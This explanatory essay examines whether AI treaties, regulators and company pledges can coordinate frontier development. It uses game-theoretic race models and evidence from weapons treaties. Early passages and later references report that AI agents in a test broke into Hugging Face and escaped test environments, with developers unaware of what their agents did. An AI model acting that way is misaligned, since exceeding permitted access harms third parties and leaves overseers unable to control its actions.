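# Can AI treaties and regulators work when their staff share the industry's blind spots?

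## What would have to be coordinated to govern AI, and by whom?

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, technical standards and professional habits that governments and companies use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the handful of firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. Training means running a very large computation over text, images and other data until the resulting system can write, program and work on problems that nobody prepared it for. Developers also let these models act as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and use a computer much as an employee would. The hazards that worry people range from help with cyberattacks or biological weapons to a system that acts against its developer's wishes and that nobody can easily halt.

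The last of these has a recent example. In July 2026, during a test, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic has reported similar events in its own tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), an article in the Portuguese business press. OpenAI ran the test and Hugging Face suffered the break-in, so even the simplest question about how to prevent it involved both companies. Governing AI is in large part a coordination problem, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together.

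### The decisions that one party cannot settle

The pace of development is the clearest example of something that has to be coordinated. A developer that chooses to train its next model more slowly bears all the resulting losses of customers, investors and staff, but its rivals have made no promise to slow down, and if they don't, one of them will release an equally dangerous model. A government can remove that disadvantage at home with a law that slows all its companies equally, but the law doesn't bind companies abroad, so the government then faces roughly the same problem with foreign rivals. In a November 2026 interview, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and also said that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump,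 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Stopping altogether raises the same difficulty, and the parties must also agree on when to stop. A promise to stop when a model becomes dangerous binds nobody until they have agreed which result on which test counts as dangerous, and who interprets it. They also need a rule for starting again, or the first firm to feel reassured will resume training and the rest will follow.

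The choice of tests also has to be coordinated, because a company can test its own model but cannot by itself make the result comparable with a rival's. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about his months on the staff of the US AI Safety Institute, the political philosopher Rob Reich (2025) complained that each company made up its own practice, called it red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) and put it on its website. A state can require particular tests of every model sold in its market, but this leaves out models that never reach that market, including those that a foreign developer uses only internally.

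The people who most need to know about an AI accident are often not the first to learn of it. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that AI companies had filed the incident reports that EU law requires, but her officials still had no overall picture, ECO reported. They had learnt of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. A late warning between states could do more damage, because a government under attack by runaway agents may mistake them for another government's weapon. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for such cases, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

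These decisions differ in how many parties they need. Two governments can benefit from a hotline as soon as they set it up, but a limit on the pace of AI development does little until it covers every developer near the frontier.

Still, only a few parties are indispensable. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, says the companies that build the models, make the chips and run the data centres are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. Having so few parties makes an agreement easier to imagine, but it also gives each of them a veto. Chatham House expects both governments to use theirs, because Washington can regulate its own companies whenever it likes and sees no gain in binding itself internationally, while Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential training processes or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The institute's description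 of international discussion as being at a standstill is now too strong. *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, says the two governments resumed official talks in May 2026 and agreed on a regular dialogue in September. But agreement on the subjects publicly reported for those talks (warnings, testing methods, misuse and military decisions) would not oblige either side to open its weights or slow its training, so the reasons for doubt remain.

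### What each kind of institution can compel

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and sometimes international organisations. It fully binds those that ratify it, which means completing their domestic approval and formally accepting the obligations. Signing commits a state to much less, only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian explainer. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. Only the EU had ratified. The convention takes effect after five ratifications,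 at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, so all three of those were still needed.

Even if it enters into force, the convention would place its duties on states and leave them wide discretion over companies. Article 3, as published in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, obliges each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts", but it declares for itself how it will do so. The EU and Norway declared that they would apply the convention's own principles to private companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expected the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's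 effect. This is a serious gap for frontier AI because private companies train most frontier models. The Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the convention and follow its application, would not be a court and would have no power to punish.

A secretariat is the permanent staff of a treaty or an international organisation. It receives documents, convenes meetings and drafts papers for delegates. The nearest example under the AI convention is the office of the Council of Europe's Secretary General, to whom each party submits its declaration about private companies. The Secretary General can record that a party has picked a weak option but cannot make it pick a stronger one. Some treaties give their staff much more power. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can enter civilian nuclear plants and check their inventories.

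A national regulator has legal power over companies within one country. It can demand information, order changes, and fine those that refuse. Since 2 December 2026, national authorities in EU member states and the EU's AI Office have shared enforcement of a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

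For frontier models, the AI Office does the work of a national regulator for the whole EU. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In early November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the earlier requests an investigation. That goes further than Virkkunen's own account, in which requests for information always come first and an investigation remains possible. The same article reports that some lawyers dispute the extent of the office's power, arguing that the EU's AI Act does not cover a model still being tested. A Commission official answered that the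 Act applies once the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

A public testing institute is a state-funded research body that examines AI models and advises government. Britain's AI Security Institute sits inside a government ministry and spends £66 million a year. Its leaders come partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it collaborates with AI companies to get access to leading models and test them before release. Reich said companies had agreed so readily to a similar arrangement in the United States because they could credibly tell the public that they were not grading their own homework. He and his colleagues worried that people would take a test as a stamp of approval, and kept repeating that they were "not a safety certification agency". Staff at such an institute can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but under a voluntary arrangement they cannot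 block its release, and a company that dislikes their findings can decline the next test.

A voluntary accord has even less legal force, since it is a public promise backed by the signatories' reputations and perhaps their fear of legislation. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is one page long and creates no enforceable federal requirement, as IANS noted.

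Regulators can fine only companies that operate in their markets, and the instruments that apply more widely depend on the consent of those they are meant to restrain. Most proposals for governing AI internationally try to solve this by giving a new or existing body both authority across borders and the power to enforce its rules.

### The argument from shared mistakes

Suppose governments managed it. The new body would still have to decide whether a test result is alarming or an explanation adequate, and people would do the deciding. A sceptic who starts from there can argue as follows:

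1. Safe AI needs coordination among rival companies and rival states.
2. Coordination needs institutions.
3. Institutions act through the judgement of their staff.
4. The people competent to judge come largely from the AI industry or its circle.
5. These people share the industry's mistaken beliefs about risk.
6. So the institutions will miss what the industry misses.

The last line is the conclusion, and the five premises above it are of different kinds. Premise 3, that institutions act through their staff, is close to true by definition. How much room staff have for judgement varies with the rules they apply, and this can be checked by observation. Premise 1, that coordination is needed, is partly logical and partly factual. If one reckless developer can harm everybody, it follows that careful developers cannot make the world safe by themselves. Whether one developer can do that is a factual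 question about the technology.

Whether coordination needs institutions (2) is a historical question. Rivals sometimes hold back without an organisation monitoring them. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described came out of a meeting between two presidents, and he named no body that would check it in the remarks AsiaOne carried.

Where competent people come from (4) is an empirical question that can be studied by counting careers. Chatham House lends the premise some support, saying that public agencies cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry's expertise and rely on what developers report about themselves. Reich's example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify content as machine-made, suggests why. A legislature can easily require them, but lawmakers lack the expertise to write the technical standard, and in his view a law passed without expert help is impossible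 to enforce. The sceptic's worry also applies to an agency that employs nobody from the industry, because its staff still work from documents that the industry wrote.

The argument depends most on the premise that these people share the industry's mistaken beliefs (5), which is also the hardest premise to establish. A blind spot here means a hazard that a group overlooks or underrates because of how its members were trained, selected or rewarded. The premise holds only if the industry has blind spots and people keep them when they move into public service. An observer can seldom confirm a blind spot before something goes wrong, and someone who leaves a company for a regulator may be leaving because they disagree with the company about such a hazard. Not every failure of oversight is evidence for the premise, either. When Virkkunen's officials read about escaped agents in the newspapers, they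 lacked information, and officials who had never met an AI engineer would have lacked it too.

The conclusion (6) is also stronger than the premises support. If competent people come largely from the industry, some still come from elsewhere, and those who share a few of the industry's mistakes need not share them all. The premises do imply that such an institution will miss the industry's blind spots more often than independent judges would. This is correlated error, the tendency of two judges to be wrong about the same cases more often than they would be by chance. How much more often is again an empirical question, and it matters because an institution that repeats a third of the industry's mistakes is still worth having, while one that repeats nearly all of them may be worse than none if the public becomes less careful by relying on it.

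The blind spots that staff share with the industry may not matter for much of their work. In December 2026 the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), and a clerk can check whether they did. They also agreed to announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend, and a clerk can't tell whether a given process achieves it. The more an agreement rests on things like dates, deliveries and counts, the less the beliefs of its staff can undermine it. But somebody still has to choose what to count, and if the drafters overlooked a hazard, it will go unchecked even when staff do their work honestly.

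Shared knowledge may also be useful. Chatham House argues that international agreements cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk, and enforcement becomes impossible when the parties keep contesting what counts as compliance. Engineers from rival laboratories who learnt the same methods can at least interpret a test result the same way, whereas inspectors with nothing in common might notice more problems but agree on fewer of them. However, two delegations that share an error will agree on it just as quickly and sign a treaty based on it. The value of shared knowledge therefore depends on whether the greater danger in a given case is failing to agree in time or agreeing on something false.

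## Why do rivals who fear the same disaster still race?

Two developers can agree that racing might end in disaster and still race, because each weighs that danger against what it would gain by getting ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to calculate how large the danger must be to outweigh the gain. Somebody still has to estimate the danger, and a fairly small error in that estimate can decide whether an agreement holds.

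### How a belief about risk changes the game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather hold back together than race each other. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. A believable promise is therefore enough for diplomacy to work in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a side that believes the promise still does better by racing.

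Suppose two developers each choose between being careful and racing. If both are careful, each gets 3 units of money or advantage. If only one races, it gets 5 and its careful rival gets 0. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gets 1. If anyone races, there is also a probability p of a disaster that reduces each developer's payoff by D, so each expected payoff falls by pD. With D set at 20, one developer's expected payoffs are as follows.

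| What happens | No risk | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Both race | 1 | 0 | −3 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival races, so both developers race and get 0 when they could have had 3. At 20% it is an assurance game. Racing against a careful rival now brings only 1, so a developer does better by being careful too. But if the rival races, racing is still better than being careful (−3 against −4), because the rival has already created the danger.

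The change comes when 5 − pD falls below 3. If D is 20, this happens when p is above 10%. Only the product pD matters, so a developer that expects a disaster twice as bad needs to believe the risk is just over 5%.

Even above the threshold, an agreement is safe only if each side trusts the other enough. A developer should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful, q, is greater than 1/(pD − 1). If the risk is 20%, the developer needs to be about 33% sure that its rival will be careful, but if the risk is 12%, it needs to be about 71% sure.

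One mistaken adviser can make a stable agreement impossible. Suppose the true risk of disaster is 20% and two governments could keep an agreement not to race. One government's adviser estimates the risk correctly, but the other's puts it at 5%. The misinformed government expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone, so it races. The other government also races if it knows what its rival believes. If both advisers make the same mistake, neither government has anyone who can warn the other.

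An adviser who exaggerates the risk makes restraint look more stable than it is. That does no harm here, but only because the example assumes that joint restraint is better than a joint race even without a disaster. Anyone who thinks slower progress would cause many deaths by delaying medicines will reject that assumption. The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the risk of disaster by more than five percentage points, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival who races.

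### How long cheating can go unnoticed

Developers face the same rivals each time they train a new model, so the prospect of retaliation gives them another reason for restraint. Suppose each side holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, then races forever. Let R be the payoff per round when both hold back, T the payoff from racing alone, and P the payoff when both race. Let k be the number of rounds before the other side discovers the cheating and reacts. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now.

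A side that keeps the agreement gets R in every round. A side that cheats gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that. Adding up each stream with its discounts shows that keeping the agreement pays when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Without the risk of disaster, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the right-hand side is 0.5. If the other side reacts after one round, a δ of 0.5 is enough. The required δ rises to about 0.71 if the reaction takes two rounds and about 0.84 if it takes four. The slower the detection, the more patient the parties must be for an agreement to work. Fear of disaster partly offsets this. If every round of racing carries a 5% risk of disaster, T falls to 4 and P to 0, and the required δ at four rounds drops to about 0.71.

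Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, works partly by making k smaller, and arms-control treaties use inspections to do this. How small k must be depends on how fast a cheater can build a lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right, three months of undetected cheating could be worth about as much as a normal lead.

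The discount factor depends on beliefs too. A developer that expects its next model to build its own successors may think that nobody will be able to retaliate two rounds from now. It then gives later rounds almost no weight, so even fairly quick detection won't deter it.

### How much safety a developer gives up to win

Developers usually choose how much testing and protection to give up for speed, rather than whether to race or stop. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that choice for several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team values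 its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e. Here e is the team's enmity towards its rivals, which ranges from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can still win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of ending up with a safe system. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower does better by cutting safety whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to do this. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25, the leader can choose 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the leader can choose only 0.2,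 and the chance of disaster is 80%, even though both teams are acting rationally.

Companies that fall behind a rival have sometimes given up safety to catch up. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

Extra teams can also raise the danger, according to *Racing to the precipice*, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information makes things worse. With μ at 0.6 and e at 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's each do best to choose a safety of 0.3, which gives a 70% chance of disaster. If they know both, the average lead is 0.2, the leader's safety also averages 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A follower that knows the gap knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win, while one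 that doesn't might give up safety and lose anyway.

According to Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. In the two-team case, with the same numbers, a leader that learns it is ahead by 0.5 can choose more safety than it would have without that information, but one that learns the race is nearly tied has to give up almost all of its safety. So the effect of sharing information depends partly on how close the race is.

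In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good, and the risk grows as the gap widens. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing (slowing down so that safety research can keep up) is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

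High risk rules out racing here because a firm that pauses can count on its rival's own fear of disaster to slow the rival down too. In the table above, where the rival had already made its choice, racing was always the right reply to a racer. A careful firm can therefore reasonably hope that others will follow its example, provided they also rate the risk highly.

In the same model, the two firms earn more by pacing together than by racing together only when the effective yearly risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both race and g is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed. If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the firms earn more by racing until the effective yearly risk reaches 10%. This calculation includes only the firms' lost profits. A government that also counted the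 harm to its citizens would put D much higher, so it could want restraint at a risk too low to persuade a company's directors.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain in this model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to recommend secrecy, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* openness, because they model different situations. In the first, rivals cannot react to each other, so knowing the size of the gap only helps the follower decide how much risk to take. In the second they can react, so knowing about each other's progress lets them respond to cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of firms facing a common disaster, finds that at high risk each firm would stop if and only if its rivals stop, which is an assurance game. When firms cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each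 waits for the other to give up first.

### What AI companies have promised each other

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic acted like the developer in the worked example that refuses to be the careful one and end up with 0.

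By June, Anthropic was saying it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). A company in an assurance game would make this offer, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma that expected at least one rival to refuse, because it would never have to follow through. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, dismisses the offer for that reason.

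To tell the two apart, the blogger thezvi proposes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound everybody. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause that bound everybody would remove only the first reason. If the other two are enough for him to oppose a pause, his disagreement with people who want one is mostly about the size of p, and better verification would not settle it.

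American companies that wanted to bind each other to a pause would also face a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without examining its justification. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. A company can lawfully pause on its own, but he thinks this would achieve little. He notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter asking all laboratories to pause for six months, and no laboratory did.

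Fudenberg and Koh report that the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, made the more modest request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. In the repeated game, such tools would shorten the delay k, making a later promise easier to keep, but they wouldn't make anyone slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised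 to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI posted that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan.

Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition law to begin, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. That holds for steps a company can take alone, such as inviting auditors, but may not hold for an agreed limit on speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. On Fudenberg and Koh's account, holding them back could make pacing harder to sustain, since rivals would see each other's progress even later.

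Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company asking for a slower race was winning it. A slowdown that keeps the companies in their current order is worth less to those behind. If a follower's payoff from joint restraint is 2 instead of 3, it will keep the agreement only if it believes the risk of disaster is above 15%. So Amodei can sincerely want a slowdown and still propose terms that a rival with the same fears would refuse.

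The companies' actions that autumn are mixed evidence. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which its *People must remain in control of the future* says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The company complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Meanwhile, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an analysis by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR was working on that analysis when Amodei called for a slowdown, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

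On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model for research on more capable successors (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). Smaller-scale research continued, and the company said it would extend the delay if its security work had not progressed enough, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Rivals can't easily verify the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can see when training starts. The blog does accept that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini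 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but those releases came before the announcement, so we can't infer from them whether Google would follow.

OpenAI had offered rivals a measure that was easier to compare. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set common limits that none would cross until they could monitor AI better. OpenAI published its own figures as a start, and he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Judging by the race models, publishing the figures could help companies that want to hold each other to a limit, but it could also show a follower how far it has to go. Developers test on different data, so they would need a common standard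 before anyone could use the figures to enforce a limit. The report mentioned no other developer that had agreed to the proposal.

Amodei now wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next, and a qualified agency could extend that period. A law changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma at 5% risk, a guaranteed fine above 1 makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. Companies that obey a statute are also not conspiring, so the competition-law problem would largely disappear. But lawmakers must first believe the risk justifies a law, and officials must then decide when a model is safe enough. OpenAI concedes that interpreting common standards will need judgement. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would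 control it (Freedom Bunker).

### Do states with different interests have anything to coordinate?

No legislature can impose a waiting period on rival governments. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks it is a mistake to call international AI governance a coordination problem. He says people who do so assume that a clever enough design could produce an arrangement that satisfies everyone, and he doubts that such an arrangement exists. Like Chatham House, he thinks Washington would gain little by binding itself, and he adds that countries without leading companies have no leverage. Governments also disagree about how much AI matters, and they will change their minds several times in the years it takes to negotiate a treaty.

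Leicht is persuasive about the politics, but states with unequal interests can still have a coordination problem, as long as both prefer some other outcome to the one they are heading for. Suppose one state is ahead and expects to win, so that racing alone would bring it 8 and racing against its rival 6. Joint restraint is still worth 3 to each, and the rival's payoffs are unchanged. With D at 20, the leading state prefers the race to joint restraint as long as it believes the risk is below 15%, so there is nothing to coordinate and Leicht is right. Between 15% and 25%, it would gain from an agreement but also from cheating on it, so the agreement needs enforcement. Above 25%, it would keep the agreement as long as its rival did.

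Whether his objection holds thus depends on what the leading government believes about the danger and the value of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models both factors for states that choose between a complete pause and a race. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and varies the winner's advantage from nothing to winner takes all. It also includes uncertainty about the technology, which can leave even the leading state unsure of victory and so weaken its reason to race.

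In public, governments and companies talk more about the value of winning. Anthropic has described a future in which China overtakes America, authoritarian regimes shape the rules, and the best models enable large-scale repression. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is an enmity close to 1. President Trump rejected the September slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American hegemony. Amodei had combined the plan with restrictions on advanced chips for China (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Such restrictions may slow a rival that refuses any agreement, but they also reduce what that rival can expect to gain from one.

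Leicht expects international agreements to be narrow and to come after something has gone wrong. One of his models is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and America had little need of more ships. He describes a costly arms race as a coordination problem, but disagrees with the idea of solving it in advance. The emergency channel that American and Chinese officials discussed two months after the Hugging Face break-in is the kind of agreement he predicted, although their talks had resumed before the break-in.

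Waiting for an accident to change governments' minds works only if they can recover from the first serious one. It also gives a few advisers a great deal of influence. Leicht imagines leaders at a crisis summit at two in the morning, with a hastily assembled group of experts and whatever proposals somebody has already written. Those experts would have to tell the leaders how large the risk is, with little time for anyone to check their answer.

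## Have treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons changed what states do?

Some of these treaties have changed what states do, but it is hard to tell how much. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons while inspectors watched. The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention, then violated it on an enormous scale for nearly two decades. Enthusiasts and sceptics can each find a treaty that supports their view, so it helps to begin with studies that cover many treaties.

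### What the statistical studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) searched about 24,000 records for quantitative studies of treaties' effects. The search found 224 studies, of which 82 reported enough detail to pool their results statistically. Together these covered 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security showed no measurable benefit. One of the researchers told Nautilus that some treaties may have done harm.

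For treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules, and enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with larger effects, according to Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. This gives reason to doubt that an AI inspectorate will work without penalties behind it.

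The review's finding is weaker evidence against arms control than it sounds, however. The review left out treaties between two countries, which include all the main nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. Governments probably insist on oversight where they most expect cheating, in which case treaties with oversight would have worse records even if the oversight helped.

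The same research suggests that treaties negotiated among fewer countries have larger effects, perhaps because each extra party weakens the text. If so, an AI agreement would benefit from needing only a few states.

The best-studied weapons treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, and all its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 13 quantitative studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

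In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to measure the treaty's effect. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify it, given the country's circumstances, and compared members with non-members that looked similar in a given year. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. The ratio, almost six to one, is more informative than the two percentages, which depend on the countries in the matched sample.

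Even a ratio that large may exaggerate the treaty's effect, because countries decide for themselves whether to join. Some never wanted a bomb and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, as South Korea did in 1975 while it had a secret weapons programme. Still others joined under one government and regretted it under the next. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but all three have reason to claim they never wanted a bomb. Matching can't fully correct for ambitions that governments hide. However, Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how much hidden ambition it would take to reverse their result, and CSIS reports that it would take quite a lot.

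Some historical evidence also suggests that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has worked. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, under which international inspectors account for civilian nuclear material, and only North Korea has withdrawn (CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*).

### Why good compliance can mean an easy treaty

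In the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists noticed that states kept most of their agreements even though hardly anyone punished violations. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administrations or events beyond a government's control, and recommended help and transparency over sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the observation in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) but thought the advice was dangerous.

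They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether music rehearsals are worth the money. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut none. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect everyone to break.

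Downs and his co-authors therefore wanted to judge treaties by their depth, meaning how far they make states depart from what they would have done otherwise. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each punishes cheating by suspending the deal. A suspension of two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Bigger cuts need longer suspensions, and even a permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. This is the repeated game from the previous section, except that the parties can also make an agreement easier to keep by asking less of each other.

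Nuclear diplomacy fits this pattern fairly well. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have required states to hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux's argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They could sign the treaty because it required them to give up very little. On the same reasoning, states would readily comply with an AI treaty that required developers to publish safety policies they already publish, but their compliance would be almost no evidence of whether they would obey a limit on training.

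### When inspectors see too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that deeper arms agreements are rare because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. Sometimes no amount of inspection can deter cheating without making the inspected state easier to defeat. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

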